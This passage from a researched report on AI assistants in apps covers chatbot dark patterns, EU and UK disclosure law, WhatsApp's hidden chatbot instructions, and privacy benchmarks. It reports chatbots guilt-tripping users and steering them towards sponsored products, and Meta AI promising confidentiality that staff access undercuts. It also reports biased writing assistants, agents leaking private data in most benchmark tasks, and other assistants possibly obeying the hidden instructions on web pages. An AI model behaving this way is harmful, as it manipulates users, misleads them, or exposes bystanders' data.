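In May 2026, the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights nonprofit, published a longer list in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026). Joshi and her colleagues reviewed existing classifications of dark patterns, kept the patterns that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples in current products. Their 37 patterns cover five areas: exploiting data and memory, misleading information, keeping people engaged, false emotional connection, and pressure to spend money.

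Some of the examples are mainly about the interface. ChatGPT has shown people in long sessions a message suggesting a break, with "Keep chatting" on a large black button and the option to stop in small plain text. Other examples are about what the model says. When the researchers told Meta AI that they had a secret, it promised not to "tell a soul", although company staff may read chats with such systems. Such a promise could be especially persuasive in a messaging app, where people already share secrets with friends.

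The list includes dark patterns that could occur as well as ones that already do. For instance, the authors found no evidence that companies time advertisements to moments when a chatbot user feels low, and they had not seen a chatbot demand payment to preserve someone's memories. They treat their tests as indicative, not conclusive, because the same prompt can produce a different reply on another day. They focus on chatbots that people use for company or emotional support, so guilt and romance get more attention than they would in a study of map apps.

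Some of the categories are also very broad. When a user wanted furniture advice, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the dimensions of the room. Joshi and colleagues classify this as "Privacy Zuckering", a term for getting people to share more than they meant to, though they acknowledge that such questions can be helpful. An assistant inside a furniture shop should ask whether a sofa will fit before recommending it. It matters more whether the assistant needs the answer and what the company does with it afterwards.

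#### Testing the models

Researchers can also test models without involving users. DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, uses 660 prompts designed to bring out six dark patterns, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products and encouraging continued use. Other language models judged the replies and flagged a dark pattern in 48% of conversations across the 14 models tested.

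DarkBench uses prompts written to provoke the behaviour, so its figure does not show that half of ordinary conversations are manipulative. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is a poor guide to the models that apps use now. DarkBench also tests models without a host company's instructions, and those instructions could make an embedded assistant more or less pushy.

Newer tests are designed to measure the effects on people more directly. ImpactBench, described in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), simulates longer, adversarial conversations to assess what happens to the simulated person as well as what the model writes. But its results can't establish what a real person would have done.

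### Do dark patterns change what people choose?

Dark patterns clearly influence people's choices in ordinary interfaces. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz offered 1,963 American adults a data protection plan at the end of a survey about privacy. The participants believed the offer was real and they would eventually have to pay a monthly fee. Among those given a plain choice to accept or decline, 11.3% accepted.

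A second group got mild dark patterns. The first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options", and people who wanted to refuse had to go through another screen. Acceptance rose to 25.8%. In a third group, people who tried to refuse also had to sit through timed pages about identity theft and then answer a confusingly worded question, and 41.9% accepted. Companies that want to keep their customers have more reason to use the mild version, because it more than doubled sign-ups without much of a backlash, whereas the aggressive version made people angry.

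A second experiment, with close to 4,000 people, compared individual techniques. Hiding information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, while messages urging people to act immediately made no clear difference. In both experiments, the price hardly mattered when people faced dark patterns, which suggests that many weren't weighing the offer at all.

Evidence about dark patterns in conversation is newer and less complete. Joshi and colleagues describe research on companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance. When users tried to say goodbye, the chatbots tried to make them feel guilty or hinted that they would miss something in 37% of cases. Such replies increased users' activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times.

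In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with an AI whose replies contained scripted dark patterns. Participants who got no help followed 71.7% of the recommendations the AI steered them towards. Those who saw a warning as soon as monitoring software detected a pattern followed 53.7%. Another group had to type a response to each warning and followed 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either of the other rates.

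Most participants (80%) flagged none of the manipulative replies. They flagged flattery and excessive agreement only 4% of the time, and followed the advice that came with it 77% of the time. The warnings still changed what people chose, but didn't make them noticeably better at identifying the patterns. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that an assistant was steering them towards sponsored products. By contrast, 31 out of 34 people spotted the lamp advertisement when they could compare two replies.

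No group in the trip-planning experiment used an honest assistant, so the 71.7% doesn't measure how much the dark patterns added. Some people would presumably have accepted the same hotel from an honest assistant. The experiment is better evidence that timely warnings help than that steering is powerful.

The findings about hidden information and obstruction probably apply to the screens around an embedded assistant, because turning off Copilot involves the same sort of menus as refusing a data protection plan. The research on defaults also supports this. The size of the effect is less certain. Luguri and Strahilevitz measured a single decision that would cost money, whereas people can tap an assistant's icon for free and see it every day. They may learn to ignore it, or eventually give in. None of these studies compared a prominent AI button with a modest one by asking users of each whether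 they were glad to have used it.

Findings about chatbots apply less evenly to assistants inside apps. Making people feel guilty for leaving depends on a relationship with the assistant, which few people are likely to have in a maps app. Flattery and padding are more likely to appear in any app, because embedded assistants run on the same kinds of model as general chatbots. The trip-planning task resembles what people ask of Google Maps, but the participants in the experiment had time to read. A driver choosing where to stop might follow a steered suggestion more readily, or might not look at it, but this is a guess.

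### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

A 2005 EU directive already prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices. A review in October 2024 concluded that the directive was still useful but left gaps and legal uncertainty online. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state instead of through 27 national laws. It would also add rules on matters including dark patterns, influencers, personalisation and addictive design.

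The proposed Digital Fairness Act is not yet law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, may change the text substantially. Neither had taken a position when EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) appeared, the day after the proposal was published.

Article 10 contains a general ban on dark patterns. A blacklist of specific designs accompanies it, with ten entries according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). The current directive also combines general rules with a blacklist. Under the general rules, an authority has to assess each case, including whether the practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. A blacklisted practice is unfair in all circumstances, so enforcement is quicker, but lawmakers can only blacklist designs they can describe in advance.

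The EU plans to ban practices including false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). A shopping assistant that invented such a claim would fairly clearly fall under the ban. Under the wider package of proposals, companies could face fines of up to 6% of their global turnover.

Most of the examples in *Imposing AI* would be harder to prosecute. The proposal covers commercial practices towards consumers, which probably include promoting a free assistant, even though the company isn't selling anything. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the existing directive already treats continuing to use a service or clicking on a link as a commercial decision. Manipulation would be harder to prove. An authority could probably make a case against a pop-up that keeps returning after the user refuses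 it, but not against a colourful icon alone. To show that an assistant habitually flatters people into buying things, investigators would need many conversations and some way to compare them with honest ones.

Article 17 would instead give users a switch to turn off features that keep them engaged. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the KIDS Act, a recent proposal on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to include addictive design in their operative provisions. For an embedded assistant, the switch might cover teasers and automatic follow-up questions, if the final wording treats them as engagement features. It may not cover a permanent icon such as the Meta AI circle, because the icon advertises a function and does little to hold anyone's attention.

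In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the Digital Fairness Act's new prohibitions but objects that it leaves users with too much responsibility for avoiding manipulation. The evidence on defaults supports her, and people who can't put an app down may be the least likely to look for an off switch. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is also sympathetic to the proposal's ideas but questions whether it can deliver effective protection.

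The Commission justifies the Act by the scale of the harm to people's finances and to their mental and physical wellbeing. Its impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. But it also credits digital technology with "indisputable benefits in choice and efficiency". An off switch suits that mixed view better than a ban, because a feature that annoys one person can be useful to another. Someone planning a holiday, for example, may want an assistant to keep suggesting the next step.

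This is a good reason to let people choose, but not to have the feature switched on from the start. If companies had to leave engagement features off until users asked for them, the holiday planner could still get suggestions, and people who never open the settings would be protected by default.

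## Disclosure: telling people that an AI is at work and under whose instructions

People can turn off a feature only if they know it is running, and they can judge its answers better if they know who instructed it. Disclosure can tell them whether they are dealing with AI, what it changed or produced, what the host company told it to do, and what it cannot help with in that app.

Suppose a customer messages a furniture shop on WhatsApp because her sofa is late. An AI assistant answers for the shop and also shortens the messages that staff write. The shop has told the assistant to offer a voucher before mentioning refunds, and the assistant has no tool for cancelling orders.

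From an "AI" label on the chat, a customer learns that an AI is answering her, but not which replies began as an employee's message, that there is a voucher rule, or that she can't cancel an order in the chat. From a note reading "Shortened from a longer message", she would learn that the text was shortened, but not that a language model did it. The shop could publish its voucher rule and still leave customers to assume that an employee applies it. The notice "This chat can't cancel orders, please phone us" is useful even to a customer who thinks she is writing to a person.

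Which answer matters most depends on the situation. A customer whose sofa is late mainly needs to know that she should phone. Someone who receives a condolence message probably cares more about whether the sender wrote it. Whether something is AI is the easiest question for companies to answer, and lawmakers have concentrated on it.

### What users notice

Kraishan (2026), in *The AI Invisibility Effect*, searched 1,484,633 English-language app reviews for signs that users were aware of AI. The reviews were posted in the US between January 2024 and January 2025 and covered 422 popular apps, 200 with AI features and 222 without. Software checked each review for 74 terms, such as "machine learning", "GPT" and "smart reply", and found at least one in 11.9% of reviews.

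This figure understates users' awareness, because about half of the reviews were of apps without AI. Among reviews of apps with AI, 23.7% mentioned it. Kraishan concludes that AI features often operate without users recognising them, and proposes the term "unconscious adoption".

App reviews are weak evidence for that conclusion. People review what pleased or annoyed them, so someone may know that AI sorts their photos and still write only about the price. The study also counts simple recommendation algorithms as AI, which few reviewers would think to name. The size of the dataset is also hard to explain, because the stated limit of 1,000 reviews per app would give at most 844,000 reviews even if it applied to each app store separately. A survey asking people which features of an app use AI would measure awareness more directly.

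Reviews that mentioned AI averaged 3.42 stars, compared with 3.59 for the rest. This could be because people notice a feature when it fails. If so, a host company that kept quiet about its assistant because of these ratings would not make users any happier.

### How recipients react to AI in their messages

In a messaging app, the recipient is often the person who knows least about the AI's role. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) is a study of smart replies, which are short suggested responses that a user can send with a tap. The researchers asked 219 pairs of paid online participants to discuss a policy issue for about seven minutes in a messaging app built for the experiment. They randomly assigned each person to have Google's smart replies available or not, and nobody could see whether a message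 they received was a smart reply.

Smart replies made up 14.3% of messages on average, and having them available increased messages sent per minute by 10.2%. Participants were poor at guessing how much their partner used smart replies. The correlation between their guesses and actual use was only 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

People who more strongly suspected their partner of using smart replies rated the partner as less cooperative and more domineering, and felt less close to them. But actually using more smart replies improved a partner's ratings for cooperation and closeness, probably because the suggestions tend to be friendly.

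The second finding is better supported than the first because the researchers randomly decided who had smart replies, so they could estimate the effect of using them. They did not randomly assign suspicion, and people may have concluded that a cold or curt partner was letting software answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a label saying "written with AI" would harm the sender.

A second experiment with 291 pairs varied the tone of the suggestions. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than either positive suggestions or Google's own. The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers excluded the suggested messages people had sent, so it came almost entirely from those messages. Google's smart replies did not make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions.

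Other research is mixed on whether people think less of a message when they suspect AI was involved. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) found no significant difference in how people rated text messages labelled as written with AI help, but it had only 26 participants, too few to rule out a moderate effect. *Human 2.0?*, a literature review, finds that messages people believe to involve AI often seem less sincere, particularly in emotional contexts. It attributes this more to the impression that the sender has handed over a personal effort than to dislike of AI.

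This suggests that apps shouldn't label every message that AI helped write. The recipient would learn almost nothing from a label on "See you at seven", and it might make an honest sender look lazy. The recipient has a much better claim to know when the assistant sends a message the user hasn't read, or changes what someone else wrote.

### Apple's summaries of BBC news

In December 2024, the BBC complained to Apple about an iPhone feature that used AI to summarise groups of notifications. One summary, displayed under the BBC's name, contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. In January 2025, another summary named Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts championship before he had played the final.

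Apple already marked these summaries with a small icon, which arguably disclosed that they were AI-generated. But the icon did not make clear which words the software had written, so people who saw the BBC's name above a sentence naturally took the BBC to be its author, and the BBC's reputation suffered.

Apple first promised to make the labelling clearer. In an update later in January 2025, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps, put the remaining summaries in italics, and let users turn them off for individual apps from the lock screen. When Apple brought news summaries back in iOS 26 later that year, it let users choose whether to have them and warned that summarising could change a headline's meaning.

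The italics show more clearly than the icon did which text the AI produced. They still don't help users spot a false summary, because the original headline is hidden until the user opens the notification, and people look at a lock screen to avoid opening everything. Suspending the news summaries protected readers more than either label could.

### Whether disclosure cures influence

Experiments on writing assistants give little support to the idea that disclosure also protects people from being influenced, by letting them discount advice they know to be biased.

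*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. Whenever the others paused, they saw suggestions for how to continue, much like Gmail's, from a model that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. People with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue its side in a given sentence.

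Their opinions shifted as well. In a later survey, 45% of participants whose assistant favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shifts in the two groups were about 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. Laziness doesn't fully explain the result, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task wrote noticeably more in line with the model.

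Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. The researchers deliberately made the model strongly opinionated, so the results show what a biased assistant could do rather than what ordinary ones do. They also measured opinions soon after the task, so the shift may not have lasted.

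A follow-up study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026), tested whether warning people about an assistant's bias reduces its influence, in two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and moved further than when people read similar suggestions as ordinary text. Telling participants about the bias did not reduce the shift, whether they were told before or after writing.

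Part of the explanation may be how people write with suggestions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes writers turning to a suggestion, reasoning about it, and then rewording it in their own tone and with their own experiences. By then the idea feels like theirs, and a warning about the assistant no longer seems to apply to it. The study can't prove that this process changes opinions, and it used an assistant that was deliberately given strong views.

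The same problem appears outside writing. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a chatbot instructed to treat the user as being in the right throughout a conversation about a personal problem. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book and could then keep it or take a cash bonus. Debriefing them afterwards lowered the share who kept the book by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the group.

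Some warnings do reduce an AI's influence. The immediate warnings in the trip-planning experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues made people less likely to follow steered recommendations. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against economic misconceptions held by Americans. It was 28% less persuasive when participants had first read that it was biased against their own party. Because ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists, this warning made people less likely to accept a correction.

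The warnings that worked either pointed to a particular recommendation or gave people a reason to distrust an open opponent. A general notice that a writing assistant may be biased does neither. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing the kinds of warning in one experiment. Until someone does, a company that finds a bias in its writing suggestions should fix the suggestions rather than rely on a label.

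### What the law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act contains the main EU rules and has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect a few days earlier, postponed other parts of the Act but not Article 50, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Companies with systems already on the market had extra time to mark AI-generated content, but this ended on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

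Under Article 50(1), companies whose AI systems interact directly with people must design them so that people are told, clearly and from the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The only exception relevant to ordinary apps is when this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret the exception narrowly. It probably covers a button marked "Ask Meta AI", but it does not cover a shop assistant called Emma with a photograph of a smiling woman.

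The duty falls on the provider, the company that offers the system under its own name, even if another firm developed it. It covers only two-way exchanges, so it does not apply to software that reads a customer's past orders in the background. An AI overview above a shop's search results is harder to classify, because the shopper typed something and got an answer but may have no way to reply.

Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. The marks don't have to be visible to people, and routine editing help such as spelling correction doesn't need them. Visible labels are required for deepfakes, and for text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Apple's summary of the Mangione story concerned a murder case and nobody had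 reviewed it, but the labeling rule might not cover such a summary, because a notification on one person's phone may not count as published text.

Someone who sends their sister an AI-drafted message has no duty to mention it, because the EU's AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the AI Office is responsible in some cases, including when one company provides both the model and the product, as Meta does with Meta AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) help companies interpret the rules but are not binding.

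Article 50 requires companies to disclose that something is AI and, to some extent, what it produced. It does not require them to reveal an assistant's instructions or say what the assistant can't help with.

British consumer law is less specific about AI but covers more of the four questions. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied it. It says businesses should tell customers about the AI if knowing might affect their decisions, and should not overstate how much AI a service involves or what it can do.

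The guidance says that agents must not mislead customers "both through what they do and do not say". A business should therefore check what its assistant leaves out as well as what it says. If the furniture shop's assistant offered vouchers to customers who were entitled to refunds and never mentioned the refunds, labelling it as "AI" wouldn't excuse the omission. The guidance also says that a deal-comparison agent should explain how much of the market it searched and disclose links with suppliers. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

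### What a host company may keep secret

Neither set of rules requires the furniture shop to publish its instructions. Model developers have their own policies on how much a host company can make a model withhold from users.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, compares the host company to an employer whose reasonable instructions an employee follows without asking why. In one of its examples, an airline gives its assistant the odd-sounding instruction not to discuss the weather, perhaps to avoid appearing to predict delays. If a passenger asks about the weather, Claude should say it can't discuss it.

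A host company may give Claude another name and personality, limit it to certain tasks, and have it keep its instructions and the identity of the underlying model confidential. But Claude should not claim to have no instructions or say it is a different company's model. It should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, although a user can set up a role-play in which it pretends to be human. Whatever the host company says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so they can look for help elsewhere. It should also give basic safety information or refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk.

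OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, takes a similar approach. The October 2026 revision makes honesty and transparency one of its five central values. The 2025 editions explain in detail how this fits with confidentiality. A model could refuse to reveal a host company's instructions, or answer vaguely, but it could not lie about having them. If the instructions prevented it from doing what a user asked, it had to decline openly. Users could ask the model to deceive them, for example in a game, but host companies could not ask it to deceive users.

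Both policies let a company hide its instructions as long as users can find out that they are talking to an AI and when it can't help. Some secrecy is reasonable, because instructions can contain unreleased prices or describe safeguards against fraud. But users can't tell a harmless instruction about the weather from an instruction not to mention refunds. A shop could solve much of this by publishing a list of subjects its assistant avoids, without the exact wording of its instructions.

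These policies also work better in a chat than in some other parts of an app. A rule against denying that something is AI protects people who can ask, but a map highlight or a paragraph above search results can't be questioned, so the host company has to disclose the AI there without being asked. The documents also describe how developers intend models to behave, and models don't always behave that way.

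### WhatsApp's hidden instructions

In October 2026, WIRED reported on instructions that WhatsApp had written for its customer support chatbot. Redact, a company that sells tools for deleting personal data, had found them in the code of WhatsApp's help pages, where browsers did not display them. Saltman (2026) reports in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* that 80 of the 545 pages contained 102 blocks of hidden text, most of them harmless. Saltman runs Redact, which benefits from publicity about accounts that are hard to delete, but the Internet Archive saved a copy of one page that includes the hidden text.

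One block covered people who couldn't delete their account because they had lost their phone or number. The chatbot was supposed to tell them that WhatsApp deletes inactive accounts automatically after 120 days, or 365 days in the US. It was not supposed to recommend contacting a data protection authority or any other regulator, or suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account for them.

The other block applied when a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action. It barred the chatbot from discussing WhatsApp's terms or liability, or referring to privacy laws such as the GDPR, even if the user brought them up. It ended with a statement that users should consult a legal professional.

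WhatsApp told WIRED that a bug had exposed the instructions hidden in its help pages and that it did not want its chatbots to offer legal advice. Rijo (2026) reports in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* that the hidden text disappeared from all 80 pages between 15 and 18 October. The instructions show what WhatsApp wanted the chatbot to do, but not how it answered users.

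WhatsApp's explanation fits some of the instructions. A chatbot that misinterprets the GDPR could do real harm, and one that promises a manual deletion that staff won't carry out would only cause frustration. Sending people with legal questions to a lawyer also tells them they need to look elsewhere. But mentioning that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp's own European privacy policy tells people they can complain to one.

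The instructions about deletion are harder to defend than those about legal action because users get no sign that anything is missing. Someone with a stolen phone would be told that the account will be deleted in four months and could reasonably think that this was their only option. If Claude received the same instructions, Anthropic's constitution would let it avoid discussing complaints, but it should say that it can't help with them. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec also counted deliberately leaving out important information as a form of deception. Neither document binds WhatsApp unless it uses Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

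Article 50 would not prevent this either, because a chatbot that introduces itself as AI meets the duty to identify itself, whatever it leaves out afterwards. The British guidance comes closer to preventing it. It tells businesses not to mislead by omission or make it hard for customers to exercise their rights, but its examples concern refunds and cancellations, not data protection.

The bug created a separate risk for people who use other assistants. If someone asked a different chatbot how to delete a WhatsApp account, it might have read the help page, including the hidden text. Both OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to treat instructions on a web page as information, not orders, but models sometimes follow them anyway.

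WhatsApp could have stopped its chatbot from giving legal advice without hiding anything from users. The chatbot could have said that it can't advise on complaints or privacy law, and linked to the part of the privacy policy that explains how to contact a regulator.

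## What the assistant may read and pass on about people

Private messages often contain information about other people. If a woman tells a friend in a chat that she is ill, the friend's assistant may be able to read the message, store the fact and later use it for something else. Researchers who study when this is acceptable mostly rely on contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Under this theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting where the information was shared.

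Privacy in this sense differs from secrecy. A patient keeps her privacy when she describes her symptoms to a doctor, but loses it if the doctor repeats them to her employer. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes the norms for sharing information by five features: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition on which it is shared. Possible conditions include the subject's consent, confidentiality, reciprocity and a legal duty to report.

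### A friend's illness

Suppose Maya tells her friend Tom in a chat that she has started chemotherapy. Tom's assistant reads his messages and also suggests products in a shopping app. A week later his partner, Elena, opens the app on their shared tablet and sees suggestions for headscarves, ginger sweets and a card for someone having cancer treatment.

| Feature | Maya tells Tom | Elena sees the suggestion |
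|---|---|---|
| Sender | Maya | The shopping assistant |
| Recipient | Tom | Elena, as well as the company that runs the shop |
| Subject | Maya | Maya |
| Type of information | A diagnosis in Maya's own words | Products that imply a diagnosis |
| Condition | In confidence, between friends | Open to anyone who uses the tablet |

Everything except the subject has changed, even though nobody stole any data and Tom may have agreed to every app setting. Nissenbaum presumes that a flow which breaks an established norm is wrong, but that presumption can be overturned after weighing the interests of the people affected, wider values such as freedom and fairness, and the purpose of the social setting. Tom gets a gift idea and the shop may get a sale, but Maya no longer controls who knows about her illness. The suggestion also works against the purpose of the social setting, since people confide in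 friends partly because they expect discretion, and they would confide less if their chats reached shops.

Small changes to the example can reverse the conclusion. If Tom types "gift for a friend having chemotherapy" into the shop himself, he decides what to reveal and doesn't name Maya, much as he might when asking a salesperson for advice.

A harder case is an assistant that reads the chat but shows the suggestion only to Tom, who already knows. The five features describe who gets information but not how they use it. Nissenbaum writes that a collaborator, Anupam Datta, has urged her to add use as a sixth feature, and that she is increasingly persuaded. Embedded assistants strengthen the case for adding it, because they often take what a person already knows and use it in a different setting.

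Norms are also hard to identify when a practice is new. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Diamantis warns that courts applying the theory would tend to favour companies, which can afford to argue about which older practice a new one resembles. A messaging company might compare its assistant to a spell-checker, while Maya's lawyer might compare it to a stranger reading over Tom's shoulder. This is a good argument for fixed legal rules, such as a ban on using private chats for shopping suggestions. The theory can still help lawmakers decide what those rules should be.

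### Why the account holder's consent is not enough

Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that people can't understand everything relevant when they give a company permission to use their data. Bystanders have a more basic objection, because companies usually ask only the account holder.

*An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025), first written in 2017, gives the example of two people who let their email provider analyse their messages. One writes to the other about Carol, and the provider learns a lot about her even though she has not consented. The EU's data protection supervisor wanted a rule that analysis based on users' consent must not harm the rights of other people the messages concern. The Commission later withdrew the proposal that would have contained such a rule.

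Carol still has rights under the GDPR. Her friends can't consent for her, so the company needs another legal ground to use her data, and for health information a legitimate interest alone is not enough. But she could object to the analysis only if she found out about it.

The best reply is that people already accept that recipients use tools on what they receive. Anyone who sends an email can expect the recipient to search it, translate it or listen to it through a screen reader, and the provider to scan it for spam. If every sender had to agree first, a blind person would need permission to have their own post read aloud. In terms of contextual integrity, this is an established norm, and it covers the traveller who had eighty family messages summarised, since he was entitled to read them all.

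But that norm covers help with reading and answering. It doesn't obviously allow a tool to remember Maya's diagnosis, combine it with Tom's purchases or reveal it to Elena, and people would be just as shocked if a translation app did these things. So the reply supports reading on request much better than it supports later reuse.

Users are unlikely to ask bystanders for permission. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of camera glasses, found that bystanders expected wearers to seek consent before recording, but wearers were often unwilling to. Unlike camera glasses, which bystanders can see, Tom's assistant is invisible to Maya.

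### Four technical protections

The first option is to process messages on the phone that received them. The scam detection Google added to its Messages app in 2025 works this way, so the conversation doesn't have to go to a server. On-device processing protects Maya from the company and from anyone who breaks into its servers, but not from Elena, who would see the same suggestion either way.

Sealed processing sends the message to a server but is designed to keep the server's operator from reading it. In WhatsApp's Private Processing, according to Meta (2025), the phone gets proof of which software the server is running and checks that proof against a ledger kept by a third party. If the two match, the phone sends the user's request, encrypted with a temporary key that Meta can't access.

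The protection depends on what the proof covers. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits advises developers to include all critical data in the proof and never to trust data outside it. Otherwise, someone could alter part of the system without the phone detecting the change. Private Processing does not cover questions that people address to Meta AI by name in a chat. Meta's ordinary servers process and store those, according to Digitec, a Swiss retailer that publishes technology guides.

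A third option is to block AI features in a particular chat. In April 2025, WhatsApp introduced Advanced Chat Privacy, which people turn on by tapping the chat's name (WhatsApp, 2025). The digital rights group EFF explains in *What WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" Really Does* (2025) that the setting disables certain AI features in the chat and stops people exporting the conversation. EFF also corrects a viral post claiming that Meta AI can read private conversations unless people turn the setting on.

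This is the only one of the four options that Maya could use herself. It still relies on Tom's goodwill, since he can take a screenshot or copy her message into another assistant.

Finally, a company can deny the assistant access unless someone addresses it. Meta says its assistant can't read WhatsApp messages unless someone in the chat shares them, according to 9to5Mac's *Anger as Meta AI chatbot added to WhatsApp, raising privacy fears*. This greatly limits how much the assistant reads, but one person's request can expose everybody's messages. This restriction also rules out an ambient assistant, which has to read or listen to tell whether anyone needs help.

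### Gmail inside Google Maps

Blocking AI in one chat does little when a company connects several of its own apps. In August 2026, Google began letting people connect Ask Maps to Gmail through Personal Intelligence, which gives Google's AI access to a person's data in other Google apps. In *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more*, Daniel (2026) describes a traveller who asks how to spend a few hours near the hotel before tomorrow's flight. Ask Maps finds the hotel booking in Gmail, suggests places nearby and advises when to leave for the airport.

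The Gmail connection is off by default until users turn on Personal Intelligence in Ask Maps (9to5Google, 2026). Google planned to add Calendar and other apps later. Ask Maps also remembers past conversations, but this depends on the user's history settings, not on the Gmail connection.

Elsewhere, Personal Intelligence can already draw on much more, including contacts, photos, Drive files, YouTube, and saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping, according to Android Authority. Google says users choose which apps to connect. Fortune (2026) warns that connected accounts could expose location histories, personal details from emails and financial data from bank notifications.

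The hotel example fits contextual integrity well. A hotel sends a confirmation so the guest can find the hotel and plan the stay, and a map that suggests a nearby restaurant serves the same purpose.

But an inbox also contains other people's emails. If Maya emailed Tom to ask for a lift to her chemotherapy on Friday, directions to the hospital would help them both. However, a suggestion about hospital parking on the car's screen could reveal Maya's treatment to Elena if she was in the passenger seat. Daniel's examples all involve reservations and flights, yet users are asked whether to connect Gmail. A setting that covered only reservations would provide most of the advertised benefit without involving Maya's email.

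### Do models respect these norms?

Even with the right settings, an assistant has to judge what to include each time it writes to someone. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfAIde as the first test of language models based on contextual integrity. Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, who published ConfAIde in 2024, had models judge whether sharing was appropriate and then write texts such as meeting summaries. GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of cases where people would have withheld it, and ChatGPT did so in 57%.

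PrivacyLens, by Yijia Shao and colleagues (2024), tested models that use tools to send emails and messages. It turned 493 privacy norms into short stories and then into tasks. GPT-4 leaked private information in 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did much better when asked only whether sharing would be acceptable.

Newer models can also recognise bystanders when asked. In an example from *IDP-Bench* (2026), a social worker wants to share group photos and a chat, and Llama 3.1 70B warns that this would expose her five clients. It is harder for a model to account for bystanders while doing another task.

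#### Agents working across apps

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks in a simulated workspace with a messenger, a calendar, maps, a to-do list, a code editor and a shop. Each task involved some information the agent should share and some it should leave out. On average, the agents leaked information they should have left out in 67.9% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although both completed most of their tasks.

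In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send Nora a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list. The model sent her all twelve, including the vet, the plumber and the dry-cleaner. The request was vague, and some people might have done the same, but a careful human assistant would probably have left out the vet.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 936 tasks across 11 apps, including Gmail, WhatsApp and Booking. Leak rates ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when run in different software, so choosing a careful model is only part of the solution.

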